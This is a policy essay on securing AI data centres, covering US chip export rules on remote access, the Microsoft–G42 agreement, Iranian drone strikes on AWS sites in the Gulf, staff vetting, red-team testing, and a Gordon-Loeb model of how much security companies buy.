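The legal basis for the licence requirement is much stronger in some cases than in others. BIS has long required licences for goods that a seller knows are going to a prohibited use, and a large rental to a Chinese company can be such a use. That covers the sale of new servers. The requirement is harder to justify for a Norwegian operator that already owns its chips and signs a new customer, because no goods move, though BIS calls the change of use a transfer within the country. The basis for the 90-day deadline for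 existing services seems weakest, since WilmerHale notes that BIS never identifies the prohibition these licences would lift.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now says this always included data centres where such a company used more than half the computing power. On that reading, an operator that bought 16,000 chips in 2024 and rented 9,000 of them to a Chinese firm has been part of a violation for two years. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable, and National Law Review openly mocks them.

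A court may take a long time to decide a challenge to the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce issued the rule without prior public comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The same act exempts export control decisions from much of the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company may have to risk a penalty before a judge hears its argument. Most sellers would rather ask their customers a few more questions than take that risk. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

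### What honest customers pay

A data centre with no Chinese customers still has to prove that it has none. Katten recommends that operators screen customers and their owners, ask how customers will use the chips, forbid resale to restricted companies, and write rights to audit, suspend and terminate into their contracts. It also advises lenders to check a borrower's compliance and to treat violations as a possible default. A large cloud company already has lawyers for this work, but a neocloud with 40 employees may need to hire some, and may lose a customer that objects to the new audit clause.

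The burden is heaviest in the five countries. Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian neocloud each want 2,000 chips for neighbouring sites in Johor. The American company gets them without a licence, while the neocloud has to apply to a bureau that already has a backlog. If the licence takes six months, the neocloud might lose its customers to the American site, even with better security.

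Better security may not help the neocloud get the licence either. When BIS reviews applications for these countries, it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces export controls, and how closely its government works with BIS. These published factors mostly concern Malaysia, and the neocloud can't improve Malaysian customs enforcement by securing its own site. BIS can still attach security conditions to a licence, but the neocloud can't know in advance which measures would get it one.

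BIS may have chosen country-level factors on purpose, to give governments a reason to prevent evasion. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter controls, while those that act against it could help their own companies. If Malaysia starts inspecting data centres, for example, all its operators might get licences more easily. Until then, the lack of inspections counts against even the honest ones.

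The rule burdens chip designers as well as data centres. Holland & Knight note that it tightens controls on companies that design advanced chips, and that those based in Israel face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### The validated end-user programme of 2024

Since 2007 BIS has run a validated end-user (VEU) programme, which lets companies that pass a review receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. It mainly served companies in China and India. In autumn 2024 BIS opened a version of the programme to individual data centres in countries where AI chips needed a licence.

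An applicant had to disclose its owners, current and likely customers, planned computing capacity, main suppliers, and plans for physical and cyber security. It also had to allow visits by US officials and report regularly on its chips and customers. The US government would also seek assurances from the host country. In return, an approved data centre could keep buying chips without asking permission each time, which matters to a company adding servers every month.

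| | Data centre VEU programme, 2024 | Remote access rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The operator disclosed them in its application | The operator shows sellers how it checks them |
| Guards, locks and cyber security | Part of the review | Not a general requirement |
| Visits by US officials | A condition of approval | Depends on the licence |
| What the operator gained | Repeated purchases without a licence | Purchases without a licence if it stays under the threshold and outside the five countries |
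| Who could qualify | Individual data centres that passed a review | Anyone, but US-owned buyers get easier terms in the five countries |

There was little time to test the programme. In January 2025, about three months after it opened, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule split it into one kind of approval for companies operating worldwide and another for sites in a single country. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that applicants for the single-country approval had to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in that country, and that BIS named timed signals as one way to do so. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS does not appear to have publicly named any data centre it approved under the programme.

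The rule of November 2026 formally ended the data centre version. It also removed the rest of the Diffusion Rule's main provisions: the worldwide licence requirement, the division of countries into tiers, the controls on exporting AI model weights, and two licence exceptions, one for small orders. The general VEU programme remains, as does an exception for chips sent abroad for manufacturing. The failure of the data centre programme is weak evidence about whether data centres would have accepted its terms, because few had time to try it.

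### Easier terms for safer chips

Burga would attach the conditions to the chip instead of the building. Under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, a company in a partly restricted country could buy chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. For the less trusted of those countries, Burga proposed cutting the limit to 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s) for chips without a security certificate from BIS.

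To get the certificate, a chip maker would have to show either that BIS could easily check whether the chip had moved to a forbidden country, or that the chip would become much less useful there. The feature would have to resist tampering, and the maker would have to report any successful attack on it. BIS has too few staff to test everything, so the makers would have to produce the evidence. The certificate would cover every chip of the same design, so a small neocloud could benefit without a security department.

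This approach has a precedent in a 2016 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which exempted encrypted data from normal export restrictions if the encryption met a strict standard. According to Burga, all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet it. The precedent is encouraging, but encryption was a fairly easy case because a company could read the standard and know what it would gain by meeting it. Nobody can say as precisely how hard it should be to tamper with an AI chip.

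Burga argued that the plan carried little risk because it only tightened the rules for uncertified chips, so the controls would be no looser than before even if someone defeated the security feature. That argument no longer works because the exception for small orders is gone. To reward safer chips now, BIS would have to loosen a rule, perhaps by waiving the licence for certified chips in Malaysia. If the security feature were then defeated, smugglers could buy chips that they can't get today. A limit of 200 chips per buyer would keep that risk small. The Chip Security Act would not reward safer chips in this way.

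### Microsoft and G42

A government can also ask one company to supervise another. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and said that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. American officials worried about G42's ties to China, and G42 had already promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. It is an agreement between the companies, but they worked out its terms with the American and Emirati governments. Both companies agreed to follow rules on security, export controls and the responsible use of AI. The full text does not appear to be public, but the terms reportedly include checks on who uses the technology, and penalties that Microsoft could pursue through arbitration in London.

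Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Biden administration had licensed it to bring the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips into its own data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400. G42 got access to American technology and a powerful partner. The American government got a supervisor in Microsoft that could see far more than a visiting official. A cloud company that runs the machines knows which accounts use them, can spot a strange new customer within days and can cut off access without going to an Emirati court.

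However, Microsoft owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership, so it would lose by reporting a serious violation and might prefer to settle a minor one privately. The US government has to decide how much to trust Microsoft's reports, and its strongest remedy is to refuse Microsoft more licences, which would punish the company that reported the problem. The agreement would work better if it required Microsoft to report certain events, such as an unexplained change in a customer's ownership, directly to BIS within a few days, and it may already do so. The agreement also can't protect the buildings from missiles, so governments have to do that.

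The arrangement still seems to have helped G42 earn some trust in its own right. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Holland & Knight report that the 2026 rule also requires licences for the Emirates, except for transactions that involve only pre-approved entities. The rule's summary mentions only the five other countries, so exporters should check the full text before relying on this.

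### Federal land and federal contracts

Inside the United States, the government can offer land. On 14 January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find sites where companies could build large AI data centres. Developers would have had to follow guidelines on cyber, physical and supply chain security, and help assess the national security risks of the models they built there. In return, they would have received sites and help with permits and power, which can take years to secure elsewhere.

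President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. The order that replaced it also opens federal land to data centres but has no comparable list of security terms. The Energy Department then chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Both have long kept nuclear material under guard, so a developer there might get armed protection nearby that it could not buy for itself. Any security duties now depend on the terms of each lease, and a developer that finds them too strict can build on private land instead, for example in Texas.

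Purchasing rules reach further, because almost every large cloud company wants government customers. FedRAMP already sets security requirements for cloud services. FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposal from the body that writes federal purchasing rules, would also stop agencies from buying products and services that include certain Chinese components, starting on 23 December 2027. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* lists the makers as the contract chipmaker SMIC and the memory producers CXMT and YMTC, along with their affiliates and others that the government may add. Bidders would have to make a reasonable inquiry into their supply chains and certify the result, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

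For a data centre, that could mean tracing the memory in thousands of servers, which would help against tampered hardware but not against careless guards or a contractor's stolen password. A cloud company can also meet the government's terms in only a few separate buildings, which does little for a developer whose model runs in one of the others.

### When the bargain works

The argument for conditional access goes roughly like this:

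1. The company badly wants something that only the government can give.
2. The government can see whether the company keeps to the terms.
3. The company believes it will lose the benefit if it breaks them.
4. The company will therefore pay for security that it would otherwise skip.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and each holds better for some companies than for others.

Of chips, sites and contracts, advanced chips are the scarcest. One American company sells most of the world's data centre GPUs, so an operator that refuses its terms has no comparable supplier. But the US government has also made the chips easier to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China. The conditions it lists include independent testing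 in the United States and proof that the buyer has adequate security procedures.

The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Slightly older chips are for sale to China, and each one that a Chinese developer can buy at home makes a rented chip in Malaysia less valuable to it. The developer could also rent 750 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres, for a total of 7,500, without any of the operators needing a licence. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for running a finished one.

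An inspector can check physical requirements, such as fences and the number of servers, in an afternoon, but it is much harder to tell what a customer does with rented chips. A company using the exception for recommender systems, for example, could rank videos on 5,000 chips by day and train a chatbot on them at night. The operator might notice the change in how the chips communicate and how much power they draw, but BIS would know only if the operator told it. US officials can also visit a data centre in China only if Beijing cooperates, so BIS may have to take Chinese buyers' security procedures largely on trust.

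BIS can withdraw a benefit quickly on paper. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) appeared alongside the removal of companies from the general VEU programme. But BIS can't take back the chips it has already let a company buy. Suppose a neocloud with 16,000 chips breaks its terms and BIS blocks all further sales. If 5% of the chips fail each year and the neocloud can't replace them:

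16,000 × 0.95³ ≈ 13,700

It would still have about 13,700 working chips after three years, though they would be old by then. The threat therefore matters most to a company that is growing fast and needs the next generation of chips, and very little to one that has bought all the chips it wants.

Large companies, unlike a neocloud with 2,000 servers, also have reason to doubt that the government would carry out the threat. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw VEU status from the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, although neither had been accused of breaking the terms. But by the end of the year it had given them annual licences, because cutting off the factories would have hurt the supply of memory chips worldwide, including in America.

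The argument leaves out that companies must also believe they will keep the benefit if they comply. A data centre that began preparing for VEU status in October 2024 saw the rules change in January, learned in May that the government would not enforce the new ones, and lost the programme the following year. Another that followed BIS's old advice about cloud services may now have to report itself for doing so. Both would be sensible to spend less on the next American security scheme until it has proved durable. BIS could reassure them fairly easily by fixing the terms of each approval for, say, five years and giving written reasons if it withdraws one early.

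## Tasks that only governments can do

Governments have to provide some kinds of protection themselves, because companies have no spies, police files or air defences. The terms of an export licence can require a data centre operator in Abu Dhabi to check its customers, for example, but they can't protect the site from drones. Amazon's losses in the Gulf in 2026 show how far commercial security falls short in a war. Governments can warn companies using secret intelligence, vet staff, test defences with the skill of a hostile state, and defend sites against armed attack. In return, companies have to give them a good deal of information about their buildings, people and networks.

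### What Iran hit in March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, each with one or more data centres. If one zone fails, the others should take over its work. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the zones in a region are all within 100 km of each other, so that data can pass between them quickly.

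The day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, objects struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, and around 60 AWS services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Emergency crews cut the power to the site, including its generators. Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Water from the firefighting caused further damage. People in the region lost banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services, according to the newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

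The table follows Amazon's updates, as reported by Halverson, in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure*, in Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) and in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

| 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Two of three zones badly impaired, the third under strain | One zone affected |
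| Late March | Still disrupted | Drone activity disrupts service again |
| April | Still disrupted | A second zone fails and the whole region goes offline |
| 15 September | Amazon cannot recover data held only in one zone; repairs continue in the other two | Amazon cannot recover any data held only in the region |

How long a customer went without service depended on whether it had a copy of its data elsewhere. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Amazon began advising customers to leave its Bahrain region in March, and that most did so before the region failed in April. The rest lost their data permanently. In late October, nearly eight months after the first strike, Bahrain and parts of the UAE were still without service.

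The backup design failed because it assumed that zones would fail separately. Suppose each zone has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. If the fires are unrelated, the chance of losing two particular zones in the same year is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

That multiplication is invalid in a war, because a drone that can cross the Gulf can reach any zone within 100 km of the first, and the attacker has the same reason to hit all of them.

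Amazon was responsible for its guards, fences and cameras, which AP notes are there to keep out intruders, not missiles. The armed forces of the UAE and Bahrain were responsible for air defence. Both countries also host American forces. No published agreement appears to have made anyone responsible for defending these particular buildings. The American Security Project found that no legal framework defines what the US government must do to protect privately owned, US-linked AI sites abroad, or who is liable when a conflict disrupts them.

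### Would a warning have helped?

A few days' notice would have been worth a lot to Amazon's customers. Suppose a bank keeps one petabyte of data (1,000 terabytes, or 8 million gigabits) only in Bahrain and can send 10 gigabits per second abroad:

8,000,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits/s = 800,000 s ≈ 9 days

The bank would have had to start on about 20 February, eight days before the war, to finish before the first strike. Iran's strikes were retaliation, so warning the bank that early would have revealed the US and Israeli attack before it began. Amazon does not appear to have said whether it received any warning. Secrecy was less of a problem after the war began. Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies as potential targets in late March, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Only an intelligence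 agency could have added which building Iran would strike and when it would do so.

US agencies are often allowed to warn companies about threats but are seldom required to. Since 2015 a US intelligence directive has required them to warn people whom someone plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap. That would probably cover the staff of a data centre that Iran planned to bomb, but it doesn't cover the machines or a plan to steal a model. For cyber threats, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act required agencies to set up ways of sharing classified indicators with company staff who hold clearances, but it doesn't oblige them to warn any particular company about a particular threat.

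A company that wants useful warnings has to tell the agency which sites it runs, what is in them and who maintains them. It also needs staff with security clearances and a secure room where they can read what the agency sends.

Even accurate warnings can backfire or fail to prompt action. If a company suddenly moves its customers out of one building, the attackers may realise that someone is reading their messages. The security chief who read the warning may also be unable to tell the finance chief why the company must spend millions on a move by Thursday. And after two false alarms, an agency will find it hard to get anyone to act on a third warning.

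### Vetting the people with access

An American employer can check the court records and references of a technician who repairs its servers, but it can't get them a government security clearance on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and the job has to involve classified information, which most work in a commercial data centre doesn't.

Congress has made exceptions for other industries. Nuclear power plants must have the FBI check the fingerprints of anyone with unescorted access, and the Transportation Security Administration checks port workers against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. A similar law for data centres should cover contractors as well as employees. In the earlier example, the engineer whose stolen login was used to close the cooling valves worked for neither the landlord nor the neocloud.

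For governments to vet their staff, companies would have to hand over names, birth dates and job descriptions, and accept that officials might reject someone without explaining why. They would also lose some good employees. A US clearance normally requires citizenship, which many AI researchers don't have, so a lighter check on everyone who can physically access the hardware or copy the model weights would be more practical than full clearances.

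Government vetting has failed in two ways. First, some people with top secret clearances have leaked secrets, including Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, the airman who posted classified documents in an online chat group. Second, spies target the vetting files. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A list of everyone with access to America's AI data centres, with their debts and foreign relatives, would help spies identify people to recruit.

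Vetting is harder abroad, since American officials can't search Emirati police files. They have to rely on the host government, or on a company, as in Microsoft's agreement with G42.

### Letting officials break in

A red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, to find weaknesses in its defences. CISA runs these tests for critical infrastructure operators that ask for them. According to American Security Project, CISA's teams have repeatedly found exploitable weaknesses in the systems that control physical equipment. In 2022 one team got into a large infrastructure company and moved between its sites. The company took security seriously but didn't notice, even when the team deliberately tried to trigger a response.

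American computer crime law generally requires testers to get the owner's permission, and a shared site has three owners. If only the neocloud agrees, the testers must stop at the edge of its network and cannot test the landlord's pumps. The companies also have to give the testers a contact who can halt the test, and share logs afterwards so that everyone can see what the defenders missed.

A careless tester could close a real valve during a test. The test report lists the site's weak points, so it needs as much protection as the site plans. A less obvious danger is a conflict of interest, because the agencies with the most skill also break into foreign systems and sometimes keep a flaw secret so that they can use it. The National Security Agency did this with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Someone stole and published the agency's attack tool, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt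 British hospitals. If a government team finds a flaw in a server controller that Chinese data centres also use, it may be tempted to keep the flaw secret. Before the test, a company should therefore get a written promise that the team will report every flaw to it within a fixed number of days.

Security testing is less exclusively a government task than intelligence or air defence. Since 2014 the Bank of England has had private firms carry out test attacks on British banks, using intelligence about the attackers those banks are likely to face. Many private testers learned their skills in government. They lack current knowledge of secret methods, but officials could brief them on those methods instead of doing the whole test.

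### Stopping a drone

Aviation law usually forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*. Jamming also doesn't work against newer drones that transmit no control signal. Even permission may not help much. Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security firm Positive Technologies, said in Вести.ru's *ЦОДы под прицелом* that Russia had only just relaxed its ban on private counter-drone systems, and that companies had nobody who knew how to use them. Вести.ru belongs to Russia's state broadcaster, but his account is probably true because it is unflattering to Russia.

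Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation units, hang nets to catch drones and install radar to spot them. Interceptors cost much more and need the armed forces. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE is considering both kinds of defence for its 5-gigawatt AI campus. The original plan put the whole campus on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, but most of it will now probably be spread across the country, with some sites underground. Officials may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, which leads the project, said only that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review.

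For the military to defend a data centre well against drones, the operator has to show it which transformers and pumps matter most, and may have to accept radar and soldiers on the site. Even then, a commander who is short of interceptors will probably protect an air base or a city first, and falling debris from a drone that is shot down can still damage the data centre.

For most customers, copies in another country are a better investment than military protection. Stokel-Walker reports that when a Russian attack destroyed a MiroHost data centre in Kyiv on 23 September 2026, only about one in 20 of the hosting company's customers suffered, because it had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

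Banks sometimes need a regulator's consent to move data abroad. Some governments insist that they keep it at home, which in Bahrain would have meant keeping it in a cloud region that no longer works. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive describes a "digital embassy", an arrangement that lets a country's data move abroad in an emergency and stay under that country's control. Banks would need approval to use one, so regulators should settle the terms before a war.

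### What to build abroad

The damage in the Gulf raises the question of what American companies should put there in the first place. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), published in August with funding from Google's charitable arm, asks which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It doesn't answer yet. Brookings plans a series of papers over nine months and has so far set out the risks it will compare:

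- A spy or insider could steal a model, sabotage the site or gain hidden access to it.
- The host government could use its own laws to demand data or change how the site operates.
- The United States could come to depend on the site, which would give the host leverage in a dispute.
- Someone could attack the site, and the host can't promise that they won't.

Brookings distinguishes between answering users' questions and training models. Answering questions is faster when the machines are near the users, which is a good reason to do it abroad, while training can happen almost anywhere. The risks are greatest at sites that develop the most advanced models, including sites that run models for internal research.

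Suppose an American developer is considering three projects in the UAE: an Arabic translation service, the training of its next model, and a system for the US military. The translation service can use an older model, and if a drone destroyed the building, the developer could still serve customers from Europe, though more slowly. Training the next model there would put the developer's most valuable file within reach of Iranian drones without giving users a faster service. The military system would add a reason to attack. Brookings hasn't assessed these projects, but its questions seem to favour the translation service and count heavily against the other two. Norway might be a reasonable place for the training.

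The best argument for training abroad is that the United States may not have enough electricity. Grid connections can take years, and some states are considering bans on new data centres. But Brookings also notes that US connection times are among the fastest in the world, so a developer that claims it has no choice but to train abroad should have to show evidence for that claim.

EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes a July 2026 US rule that moved the UAE into the same export group as close US allies. G42 and its cloud arm Core42 can buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, and eight American companies got similar terms for their Emirati projects. The article mentions no conditions about air defence or keeping copies elsewhere. The April deadline would be a good time for the US government to add both, since G42 will probably want an extension.

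### Company models in government laboratories

In partnerships with America's national laboratories, AI companies bring their models into government buildings. The laboratories, which include three that maintain the country's nuclear weapons, contribute decades of scientific data and supercomputers that can simulate things nobody can safely test. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. A 2025 law gave the Energy Department $150 million for this kind of work with industry.

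A model held at Los Alamos is better guarded than it would be at most companies, but CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* identifies several new risks. Classified weapons systems stay on separate networks, while much of the joint work happens on the ordinary research systems around them. Someone who broke into those research systems to steal a company's model could also obtain information related to nuclear weapons.

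The government might then mistake a commercial theft for an attack on its nuclear forces and retaliate too strongly. CSIS suggests that this danger could also deter some thieves. It would probably deter a careful intelligence service, but not a hacker with a stolen password who doesn't know whose system he has entered.

CSIS also worries about the partners with the weakest security. The administration has proposed an American Science Cloud through which government, universities and companies would share data. A Chinese state-linked group known as Silk Typhoon has already used stolen API keys, which programs use as passwords, to take data from valuable targets. It could steal laboratory data through a university with weak security, without breaching the laboratories themselves. CSIS recommends strict checks on who may join and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. It also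 wants AI companies designated as critical infrastructure.

### One project for several countries

The closest form of cooperation would put companies and governments in the same organisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies train the most advanced models together at a few heavily protected sites. They would start with a pilot, invest more if it went well, then bring in the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with rival states. Access to scarce chips would be the main incentive to join.

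The paper argues that such a project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. Cost is part of the reason, because few companies could pay for the largest future training runs alone. The paper estimates that by 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power, and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment.

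Security would be simpler in some ways if a single government body controlled a data centre's entrances, cooling pumps and computers. No lease would be needed to settle who responds to emergencies at night, and officials could vet staff and test defences without asking several companies for permission.

But the project would also concentrate a lot of computing power in one place. The UAE reportedly now wants to break up a campus of the same size, five gigawatts, because of Iranian drones. The partners could spread the work over several sites, but each site would need the same protection, and the limits on outgoing data at the highest security level might rule this out. Every ally would also vet its own citizens, so a spy would apply through the country with the loosest checks. Before anyone spends billions, a pilot could test whether the allies can agree on vetting.

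### Who pays, and who gets protected?

Taxpayers may object to paying for the defence of some of the world's richest companies. Local police in the United States already face this problem. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Police1, notes that the officer who answers an alarm will come from a few miles away, and recommends that operators help local forces plan and train.

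Governments and nuclear operators share the cost of security in two ways. In Britain an armed police force guards nuclear sites, and the operators pay for most of it. In the United States, operators must be able to fight off a defined group of attackers, but since 1967 the rules have not required them to design plants to withstand attack by an enemy state. If data centres were treated similarly, companies would pay for guards, nets and copies in another region, and governments would pay for interceptors.

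American companies could afford their part. American Security Project estimates that closing existing gaps by 2030 will take at least $500 billion in additional computing capacity and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences, so the defences would cost 0.4% as much as the computers. Free protection would also encourage companies to build in dangerous places. Insurance in the Gulf has become much more expensive, which is a useful signal of the risk of building there, and a promise of American air defence would weaken that signal.

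Smaller companies have reason to fear that officials will favour the firms they already know. An early warning is worth money because a cloud company that hears first can book spare capacity in a neighbouring country before its rivals do. Governments could publish the criteria for help and warn every company that meets them at the same time. The criteria should depend on the harm that a failure would cause. If they depended only on size, a huge site that makes advertisements would qualify, but a small one that dispatches ambulances would not.

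Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some of it is necessary. Oracle won't say where all its new Gulf sites are, but hiding locations is of limited use. In April Iran released a map of the first part of the UAE campus, and sources confirmed to Reuters that the location, which had not been public, was correct. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "on Google Maps". Governments should focus on hiding the defence plans, and publish what they spend on each company and how many serious flaws remain a year after a test. A legislative committee with clearances could examine what stays secret.

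The most serious objection is that military ties can make a data centre a target. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS for various purposes, including running an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, though nobody has shown that it did so in Bahrain. An interceptor battery placed at a data centre would also be a military target. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can itself become a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action, although the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians.

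Keeping military work in separate buildings would reduce this risk but not remove it. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company, and disrupted email, payments and navigation, according to Mint's *Decoded*. The attack was reportedly retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, including those of MiroHost, a hosting company that was not an army supplier. Iran has since threatened anyone in the region who gives money, land or energy to the AI companies it blames for attacks.

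A bank that rents servers in Bahrain would surely want to know whether the Pentagon rents nearby servers. Cloud companies could promise in their contracts to keep military customers in separate buildings, or at least to tell other tenants when they don't.

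## When cooperation works and when it fails

A company that weighs the cost of security only against its own losses will spend less on it than is best for everyone. A simple economic model shows how large the gap can be.

### How much security to buy

The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the model in 2002. A company spends z million dollars on security. The chance of a breach falls as z rises, but each extra million helps less than the one before. Suppose an AI developer faces this chance of losing its model to thieves:

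p(z) = 0.4 / (1 + 0.1z)

If it spends nothing, the chance is 40%. Spending $10 million halves that to 20%.

If the theft would cost the developer $1,000 million, it should choose the z that makes the sum of its expected loss and its spending as small as possible:

1,000 × 0.4 / (1 + 0.1z) + z

The first million saves $36 million in expected losses, but the 54th saves slightly less than a million, so the developer should stop at about $53 million. Calculus gives the same answer:

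40 / (1 + 0.1z)² = 1, so z = 10 × (√40 − 1) ≈ 53

A 6.3% chance of theft remains, and the developer is right to accept it if it counts only its own losses.

Now suppose the theft would cost other people a further $3,000 million, perhaps because a hostile state would use the model to attack banks and hospitals. With a total loss of $4,000 million, the best spending is much higher:

160 / (1 + 0.1z)² = 1, so z = 10 × (√160 − 1) ≈ 116

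Spending the extra $63 million would halve the chance of theft to 3.2%. This would cut other people's expected losses by $95 million but the developer's by only $32 million, so a sensible developer won't spend the money.

A government could close the gap by requiring the spending, although it would have to know roughly how much to require. It could also make the developer liable for everyone's losses, but that works only if the developer could pay $4 billion, which a small neocloud could not. A subsidy of 75 cents for each dollar spent would lead the developer to spend the same $116 million. It would cost taxpayers $87 million, including $40 million for protection the developer would have bought anyway.

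Nobody knows the real curve for any data centre, but there would still be a gap with different numbers. If each dollar reduced the risk half as effectively (0.05z instead of 0.1z), the two answers would be about $69 million and $159 million.

The model also considers a single breach, but real attacks often come in bursts. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover these. A company may therefore gain more from a warning just after an attack on its neighbour than in a quiet month. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) accounts for security measures that wear out. It finds that holding these measures costs less, on balance, than the original model implies, which would justify spending more.

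The original model also leaves out the attacker's choices. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) models attackers who react to what companies spend. If a thief who wants any valuable chips avoids a well-guarded building and targets another instead, part of the first owner's gain is the second owner's loss. The best total spending on security could then be lower than the original model suggests.

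### Shared interests, or rules instead

In the model, companies provide less security than governments want, which is the main argument for aligning incentives before asking companies to cooperate. Carr (2016), in *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies*, found a similar gap in Britain and the United States, using policy documents and anonymous interviews with officials and companies. Companies accepted responsibility for security only until preventing an outage cost more than dealing with one, while governments expected them to go further and protect national security.

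Carr also cites a 2013 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in which companies said the government had not made a convincing business case for more spending. No such business case exists for the developer in the example, because the extra $63 million would leave it worse off.

Carr concludes that successful partnerships have either shared interests or rules governing the partners, and that cyber security had "neither shared interests nor rules in sufficient quantity". Sometimes the prospect of a rule is enough. Nvidia may have made its tracking software compulsory because of the proposed Chip Security Act, and it might not keep the requirement if the Act failed.

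Dunn-Cavelty and Suter (2009), in *Public–Private Partnerships are no silver bullet*, call cooperation "not only useful, but inevitable". They want companies to organise and regulate themselves as far as possible, while governments coordinate their networks and find ways to motivate them. Carr objects that elected leaders could then escape responsibility for national security, since voters can't dismiss a company's head of security. Self-organisation seems reasonable for threats that mostly hurt the company itself, such as the theft of spare GPUs, but it is a poor way to protect a model whose theft would mostly hurt others.

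### Deciding who acts

According to research that Carr summarises, partnerships are more likely to succeed if the partners make the main decisions at the start, set achievable goals, state who is responsible for what, give each partner a reason to take part, and monitor progress. CSIS's *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection* finds that partnerships built around a project do better than those built around a process, partly because project-based partnerships have clearer missions and deadlines. By this reasoning, a plan to require second approvals for all cooling valves by June would do better than a standing committee on cooling security.

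It is better to divide responsibility by task than by attacker, because the attacker may be unknown. The property company, for example, can reopen its valves without knowing who closed them. Companies have often wanted to divide responsibility by attacker. Carr quotes testimony to Congress that industry would handle minor threats and leave organised crime, terrorists and hostile states to the government. But when hackers broke into Sony Pictures in 2014, security specialists thought an insider was the most likely culprit, and the focus later shifted to North Korea.

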